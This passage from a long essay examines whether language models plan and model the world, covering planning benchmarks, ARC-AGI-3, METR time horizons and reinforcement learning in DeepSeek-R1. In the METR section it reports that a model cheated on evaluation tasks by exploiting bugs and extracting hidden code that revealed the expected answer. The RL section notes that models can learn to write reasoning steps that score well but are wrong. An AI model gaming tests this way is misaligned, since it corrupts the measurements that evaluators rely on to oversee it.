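A score of 0.184 means the lists shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten, so even the best model matched DINOv2 only modestly.

The JEPA learned from pairs of texts about the same image, and training pushed its representations of the two texts together. Two descriptions of a dog on a beach describe the same scene in different words, so the network learns to keep the scene. A next-token model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author's vocabulary and style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the next-token model therefore uses part of its representation for wording, which has no counterpart in an image.

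The comparison with Qwen is less impressive than it looks. Two of the three texts for each training image came from a captioning program that took the image as input, so the captions added visual information to the training data. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when the researchers replaced those captions with a paraphrase written without the image. Another training run of the large JEPA, with a different setting, scored only 0.121. The comparison with the next-token model of the same size is fairer, since both learned from the same texts.

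Alignment measures whether two models treat the same scenes as similar, not whether either can reason or predict what will happen if someone throws a ball for the dog. Qwen can write an answer, but the JEPA's encoder can't. A high score may even require discarding information that an agent needs. A robot has to know where its camera is pointing, but captions rarely mention this, so Balestriero and LeCun count it as noise. Their theory also leaves out JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun's proposed agent would use to plan.

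### Planning inside the network

There is now good evidence that LLMs sometimes look ahead, although LeCun's description of them as systems that produce one token after another suggests that they never do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it had candidates for the final word active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing the candidate changed the line.

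*Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that a probe may find information about later words in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. This is possible because some features that help predict the next word also happen to contain information about later ones, an explanation that *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions under the name "breadcrumbs". To show that a network is planning, researchers therefore have to alter the information and see the later text change.

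How far ahead a language model plans depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations contained about later tokens before the model wrote anything. When the model generated sentences from a simple grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. When it had to find a path between two given points, the activations also contained a good deal of information about later steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that such hidden planning appears as models grow.

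This counts against the claim that LLMs cannot plan at all, but the plans concern the model's own text. A poet who picks a rhyme in advance controls every word leading up to it, while an agent acting in the world also has to predict how other things will respond.

### Language models as simulators

Some researchers test that ability directly by having an LLM simulate the environment. The model receives a situation and an action and must predict what changes.

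*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could simulate text games, in which a program determines exactly what each action does. The paper called GPT-4's performance impressive but found the model unreliable as a simulator. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, the hardest cases involved arithmetic or changes that the environment makes by itself, such as a sink filling from a running tap while the player does something else. The survey also cites a 2026 study in which agents that operate computers were fairly good at identifying the result of a single step but much worse at planning a whole procedure.

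*EnvSimBench* (2026) makes the task easier by giving the model the full current state and the logic behind the action, so errors can't come from forgetting earlier events. LLMs still made characteristic mistakes. In *GlobeBench*'s (2026) description of these mistakes, simulators sometimes invented a rule and refused an action that the real environment would have allowed. An agent that practised in such a simulation would learn to avoid an action that works.

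Training improves the predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents an LLM trained specifically to simulate the environments agents work in, such as command lines and apps. It cites earlier findings that either further training on examples or RL makes simulations more accurate. So ordinary LLMs may be poor simulators partly because nobody trained them for it.

Accuracy at each step still doesn't guarantee that a simulation is useful for planning. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) includes a more practical test, in which an agent plans a series of actions inside the LLM's simulation and the researchers then replay them in the real environment. Only errors that affect the plan matter in this test, so a simulator can pass with many errors or fail because of one.

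### From knowing about the world to choosing by consequences

*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that fits the Othello research. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces the camera image to a position on a floor plan, then computes motor commands from that position. The network uses a world model because its output depends on this simplified picture of the room. The paper leaves the effects of actions to future work, so by its definition the vacuum cleaner could have a world model without ever predicting what would happen if it turned left.

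Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict which moves are legal, but it has no goal that would favour one legal move over another. The taxi network does have a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that it mainly follows an internal compass, which favours legal turns in the destination's direction. When they disabled the compass, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. Following a compass is different from comparing routes by where they lead, even though the network encodes where most streets lead. MuZero does make such comparisons, because its designers wrote a search procedure that requires them.

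The theorem by Richens and colleagues has the same limitation. It shows that a generally competent agent must have learned the effects of its actions, but not that the agent uses this knowledge to choose what to do. For example, an LLM could correctly say what a command will delete when asked, but then run the command without considering those effects.

Developers can try to close the gap by having the model write down its predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses RL to train LLM agents to predict the next state of their environment after an action. The trained model reasons in text before it predicts, and when the outcome depends on a person's reply, it considers several possible replies. An agent that did this for each option and then picked the best would be planning with a world model in the full sense, without a separate module for prediction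 or planning. Researchers could check whether its choices depended on the predictions by changing a predicted consequence and seeing whether the agent chose differently, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

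## Tests of planning and of learning in unfamiliar environments

An LLM that has a model of its surroundings may still use it badly, so researchers also test how well LLMs act. In some tests, the LLM is given the rules of a small world and has to make a plan. In others, it has to work out the rules by trying things. In 2023, LLMs planned poorly even when given the rules. By late 2026, the best ones did well on both kinds of test.

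### Stacking blocks

In 2023, sceptics most often cited results from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which had built *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning problems for LLMs. Many of its problems use Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI research in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks. The hand can hold one block at a time and lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

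In one puzzle from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, the red block sits on the blue one and the yellow block sits on the orange one. The goal is to have orange on top of red. The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

The goal doesn't mention the yellow block, so the planner has to notice that it is in the way. In a later version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved only about 34% of such puzzles, and further training on Blocksworld did little to help the older GPT-3.

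The group also wrote a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but renames the actions. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome", so the solution above is now to feast, succumb, attack and overcome. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which ignores what the words mean, but GPT-4's success rate fell to about 4%. It had apparently been relying on training text about blocks and hands, not working out what each action would do. People would probably find the disguised puzzles harder too, but someone with a pencil could still check four steps against the rules.

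In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, an LLM trained with RL to reason at length before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that this version solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. They called this a "quantum improvement" but thought the benchmark was still far from solved.

A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), puts o1 in a new category, large reasoning models, instead of calling it an LLM. It describes earlier LLMs as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as an "approximate reasoner". Under these terms, o1's success doesn't contradict the statement that LLMs can't plan, even though o1 came from the same line of development as earlier LLMs. The paper also reports that o1 was expensive and still made mistakes. An ordinary LLM paired with a program that checks its plans could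 sometimes match o1 for less money, and the checker guaranteed that any plan it accepted was valid.

PlanBench is now nearly solved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of its problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, with no added planning method. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but it solved every problem in three of the four sets when extra software helped it translate the problems into a formal planning language.

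### Harder plans

PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests LLMs on 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The LLMs had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all names.

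| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a leading planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training data. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score. By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134).

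One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Under LeCun's compounding-error formula, a plan that long has at least an even chance of being valid only if the risk of an uncorrected error at each step is below about 1 in 2,500. The plan came from an elevator-control domain with a lot of repetition, and GPT-5 could check its work before answering. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that long LLM outputs are bound to fail.

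The planning programs still have advantages. They typically need seconds on one ordinary processor, whereas the LLMs need clusters of specialised chips. Scorpion Maidu solved about twice as many planetary rover problems as Gemini. Conventional planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which the test did not require.

In all these tests, someone has already written down what every action does, which a model-based RL agent works out for itself.

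### ARC-AGI and its games

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and in 2019 he published a test of this, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, and about five minutes per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025.

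For five years LLMs grew much larger without doing well on ARC-AGI-1. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation that runs the tests, reports that even the newest base models still did poorly in March 2026. By November 2026, the best reasoning models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap between base and reasoning models supports the narrowest sceptical claim of 2023, that more next-token prediction alone would not be enough.

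ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games draw on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration and holds back 110 harder ones for testing.

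Ten members of the public tried each game, with no instructions or practice. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free, but a wasted move is not. For each level,

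level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap for an AI that beats the human figure. The human figure is roughly the median among those who finished the level. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose an AI takes twice as many actions as the human figure and completes only the first three levels. It gets 0.25 for each, so its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%. If it finished all five at the same pace, it would get 25%.

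In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published two months before the release, the foundation predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. The launch scores seemed to support this prediction, but the newest results look very different, as these figures from the foundation and from ARC Prize's results page show.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
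|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (launch) | – | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

In July, GPT-5.6 was good at the static puzzles but still failed at most of the games, so learning by acting required something beyond the skill used to solve the puzzles. Many smaller or cheaper models now show the same gap.

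### What kind of system leads

The leading entries are LLMs with reasoning training and some way of keeping notes. None is a plain base model or a separate model-based RL agent like MuZero. LLMs were not certain to lead, since a small image-processing network won a trial contest on three hidden games in the summer of 2025. It used RL to learn which actions would change the screen and scored 12.58%, largely by searching until it found a solution.

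ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest version of GPT-6 scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

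It did this by recording in its notes where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each instruction is the colour of a moving part. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict how the guards would move, and a third to compare those predictions with what happened on screen.

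This is planning with a world model that the LLM wrote in text and code while playing, rather than a network trained for the purpose. Some developers build this approach into the software around the LLM. In Tycho, for example, an LLM can have a runnable model of the game built and tested for use in planning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho with a self-reported score of 100% on the public games in July 2026. The agent in *Schema* (2026) also infers an unknown game's rules in the form of a program.

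The results count against Byrnes's prediction, in a February 2026 interview with Doom Debates host Liron Shapira, that LLMs struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done or written about. ARC-AGI-3's designers made each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set, and the best LLMs now learn them in fewer moves than people do. Byrnes admitted in the interview that LLMs' recent abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand.

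Byrnes's argument about continual learning is less affected. The rules of one of these games fit on a page, whereas he doubts that LLMs can build up a new science over years. The games are also deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 as AGI. Learning the games was also expensive for GPT-6. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

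### Interface and practice

A low score may reflect the interface more than the model. In one variant of an ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that let it search its history of moves with code. The model could evidently see the grid and make the moves, but needed help keeping track of past moves. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the same harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) tried to separate vision from reasoning by rewriting the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text, though some of the puzzles are too spatial to convert exactly.

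How much help a test should allow is partly a matter of judgement. A harness written by people who have studied the games may contain the insight that the test is meant to measure. The provider adapter contains no advice about the games, and people also carry their memories from one move to the next, so 99.9% seems a fairer score to compare with human players' results than 62.7%.

Training on similar puzzles can inflate a model's score. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green, although its prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. It must have learned the test's colour code in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the first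 two tests, intentionally or not.

The public games are especially poor evidence. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reported that all 25 can be solved by strategies that need no intelligence, such as pressing the same key repeatedly. The foundation does not use them for official scores. The hidden games are better protected and deliberately different from the public ones. But developers could still have trained their models on thousands of invented games of the same general type, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months is therefore good evidence that LLMs can learn this kind of game quickly, but weaker evidence that they can learn anything unfamiliar as quickly.

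Benchmarks have been more useful for refuting claims that LLMs can't do something than for establishing them. GPT-4's score of 4% on Mystery Blocksworld showed a weakness in that model, but not a limit of LLMs in general. A score of 231 out of 360 on disguised problems refutes the claim that LLMs fail whenever the words lose their meaning, even if those LLMs have other limits.

### Longer tasks

ARC-AGI-3 games last minutes. A single adventure in the dungeon game NetHack can take tens of thousands of moves, so it tests whether an agent can stay on course for much longer. In BALROG, a 2024 benchmark of games for LLM agents by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, the best model got only about 1.5% of the way through NetHack. Some failures occurred even though the models had the relevant knowledge. For example, models that could explain, when asked, that rotten food is dangerous still ate it during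 play. Those models predate nearly all the progress described above, so the score doesn't show what LLM agents can do now.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on long tasks in a more practical setting. It gives AI agents self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do the same jobs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time t that a person needs. The curve has the form

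P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish faster than people.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a longer set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*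 (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizons of individual models. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were long enough to test it, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. The new set has longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that uncertainty about human completion times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

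The same multiple on METR's scale may also be harder to achieve at some points than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, models have had to improve faster since passing 30 minutes to keep the same doubling time.

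Cheating by models is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR's original tasks all had answers that a program could check. The November update added some that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although they rated those of the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks that need judgement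 to establish a trend.

Ordinary work inside AI companies also looks harder for models than METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task their models could complete with 80% reliability. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to each task, and an employee who knows the project might finish the same work much sooner. Naam also inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability instead of using direct measurements. But OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

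One would expect this gap if LLMs owe much of their recent progress to RL on tasks with checkable answers. The gap is a reason to doubt that an LLM with a one-week time horizon on software tasks could do a week of unsupervised research. But it does not favour model-based RL over LLMs, because agents such as MuZero and DreamerV3 have also depended on clear rewards.

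## What search and reinforcement learning added to language models

In 2023 the obvious way to make an LLM plan was to put a search program around it, as DeepMind had done with the networks in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Several groups tried this and got good results on puzzles. A cruder method later transformed LLMs. Developers had the models attempt problems with known answers and reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer.

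### Search around a language model

An LLM that writes its answer from left to right commits early. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this matters with the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it solved only 4% of a set of fairly hard games. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

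The program treats each partial solution as a position in a game. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13 to combine into 24, it prompts GPT-4 for several possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts GPT-4 to rate whether each set of remaining numbers can reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five most promising sets, prompts for the next step from each, and repeats. In this example, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games with this program and no further training.

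The program also used far more computation than a single attempt. But when GPT-4 made 100 separate attempts at each game, which cost about two thirds as much as the search, at least one attempt was right in only 49% of games. Search therefore did more than give GPT-4 extra attempts. It helped much less where GPT-4 was already good, raising its score on school mathematics problems from 86% to 90%.

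The search also depended heavily on the LLM, because a search program can only choose among the steps that the LLM proposes. When Yao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to judge the positions and GPT-4 to propose the steps, the success rate fell from 74% to 64%. With the roles reversed, it was 31%.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, came closer to model-based RL. They argued that LLMs lack an internal world model, and then used the LLM itself as one. One prompt asks it for possible actions. Another describes a situation and an action, and asks what the situation will be afterwards. The search goes through four steps in each round:

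1. It follows the most promising actions it has already explored, until it reaches a situation it has not explored further.
2. The LLM proposes new actions there and predicts the result of each.
3. The search continues from one of those results, still in imagination, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. It uses the rewards along the way to update the estimated value of every action on the path.

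In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q + w × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's estimated future reward, N is the number of earlier visits to the current situation, and n is the number of visits to the situation that the action leads to. The weight w sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried, a compromise that MuZero's formula also makes.

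Hao and colleagues tested the method on Blocksworld with LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, by the length of the shortest solution.

| Model and method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

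Here the search could rely on a program that listed the legal moves and a reward that counted how many of the goal's conditions each predicted situation met. School mathematics problems offer neither, and on those, ten rounds of search got 48.6% of answers right, barely more than the 46.8% from writing ten answers and taking the most common one.

The Blocksworld result also weakens Hao and colleagues' starting premise. Their method did not change LLaMA's weights, so the model could already predict what would happen to the blocks. It lacked a procedure for using those predictions to choose a move.

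Others had larger plans of this kind. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that the company's upcoming Gemini model would combine the strengths of AlphaGo and an LLM. That December, *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) proposed a research programme for LLMs that reason with explicit models of the world and of agents, with Hao and colleagues' method as a leading example.

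### Rewarding answers that check out

Developers had already used RL from human feedback to train chatbots, but it had changed the chatbots' manner more than their ability. The New Atlantis essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (summer 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam before this training and 77% after it, though the two versions did about equally well on a wider range of tests. The essay predicted that further kinds of RL would soon make "next-word prediction" a poor description of LLMs.

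OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. The company reported that o1 improved both with more RL and with more time to think, but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a fuller account in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers began with a base model of 671 billion weights and gave it no human examples of reasoning to copy. At each training step, the model received 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic and wrote 16 answers to each. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against tests. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places, but not on the content of the reasoning.

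The training rule, called group relative policy optimisation, scores each answer against the others in its group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A smaller group of eight answers might contain two right ones, each with a reward of 1, and six wrong ones, each with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. If six of the eight were right, each right answer would score only +0.58, so a right answer counts for more on a hard question.

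This is a very simple form of model-free RL. The LLM is the actor, and the group average replaces the critic, which would otherwise be a second network of about the same size. The rule includes no prediction of what a reasoning step will lead to. Every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including tokens in a detour that contributed nothing.

After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. The model also wrote much longer answers, although it was not rewarded for length, and it increasingly checked earlier steps and changed its approach. Partway through one algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its work.

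R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1, the version it released as a chatbot. It then trained R1 further for helpfulness and safety.

Under this rule, the model learns nothing about how to solve a question if every answer in the group is wrong, because none scores better than the average. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one correct answer in a group of 16 only 1.6% of the time. This may be why the base model mattered so much. In DeepSeek's early trials, models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models of 32 billion and more did. Size was not the only factor, since a model of 7 billion weights that already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% through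 RL, compared with 7.9% for a version with conventional training.

### Why tree search lost out

DeepSeek had also tried AlphaZero's approach. Its researchers divided answers into parts, searched through possible continuations guided by a value network, and trained both the LLM and the value network on the solutions they found. Guo and colleagues give two reasons why this did not scale. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and when the researchers limited the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network also had to learn to judge unfinished reasoning, which proved very hard. AlphaGo had become stronger because its value network kept improving, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle.

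Rewarding each step of the reasoning was disappointing for similar reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to tell whether one is correct. When a trained network judges the steps, the LLM can also learn to write steps that score well but are wrong.

Guo and colleagues found that search with a ready-made value network could improve answers at inference, though it did not work as a training method. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into RL with verifiable rewards. It treats 256 tokens as one move, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves deep. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) surveys many other designs. But the simpler method became standard for improving mathematical reasoning, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

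AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cited as a success for learning from experience, shows that search can work when each step can be verified. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. A language model proposes steps, a search in the style of AlphaZero explores them, and Lean rejects invalid steps and reports what remains to be proved after each valid one. DeepSeek's search had no such checker. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score, though some solutions took days.

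AlphaProof is good evidence that an LLM can benefit from search, but not that it needs a learned world model. Lean supplies the exact consequences of each step, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. A year later, experimental LLMs from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without formal search, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

### New ability or better use of old ability

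R1-Zero may have improved because RL taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because RL made it reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

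Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, with these chances of success:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with 1 attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

RL has made the model far better on a single attempt, but it has also lost a problem that it used to solve occasionally.

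Yue and colleagues found that, across mathematics, coding and problems with pictures, the RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did. In another comparison, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL version could. The base model was also quite likely to write the same solutions as the RL version.

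Lucky guesses could inflate such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six clear cases. The pattern also held for coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

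The base models had not reached the limit of what networks of their size can do, since they could learn reasoning from a teacher model that RL with these methods had failed to find. When Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had learned from R1's written solutions, it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. In DeepSeek's earlier tests, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after RL and 72.6% when it learned from R1's solutions instead.

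Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. Nvidia researchers soon reported that it did. In their 2025 project, ProRL, a small model trained for much longer solved problems that its starting model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the training follows a curriculum.

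*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reached a conclusion closer to that of Yue and colleagues. It compared 20 RL-trained models with their starting models and divided each gain into three parts. "Finishing" means answering before running out of tokens. "Reliability" means being right more often once finished. "Reach" means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus problems for which the reverse was true.

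When the token limit was tight, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit, and the starting models closed most of that gap without RL when given more tokens. When the limit was generous, the gain came mostly from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems that were beyond the starting models added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL version had solved, 3.5% still looked like new ability after Yang reran them or read the solutions. For the second version of ProRL, finishing more answers accounted for the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in its training.

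The 20 models are a poor guide to the leading LLMs, though. Eighteen have 7 billion weights or fewer, and all 20 started from models that could already reason at length, which left less for RL to add.

An intermediate answer is that RL changes a small but important part of what a model writes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested several explanations by intervening in a base model while it worked on hard competition problems. Its subtitle summarizes the result as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL can help create new abilities, but that the credit then belongs to the whole system, in which search, interaction or new information changes what the model gets to try. AlphaProof fits that description well.

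The dispute matters less for transformative AI than it seems to. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right attempt. Reliability matters more in longer tasks. By LeCun's compounding-error formula, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never complete a 100-step task correctly, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time usually will. RL could therefore let a model complete long tasks that its base model almost never finishes, even if the base model could have taken each of the steps.

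For the same reason, saying that the base model could already do a task is less informative the longer the task is. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given enough attempts. A base model presumably also has some chance, though far too small to matter, of writing one of the new proofs that LLMs produced in 2026.

### Tasks without an answer key

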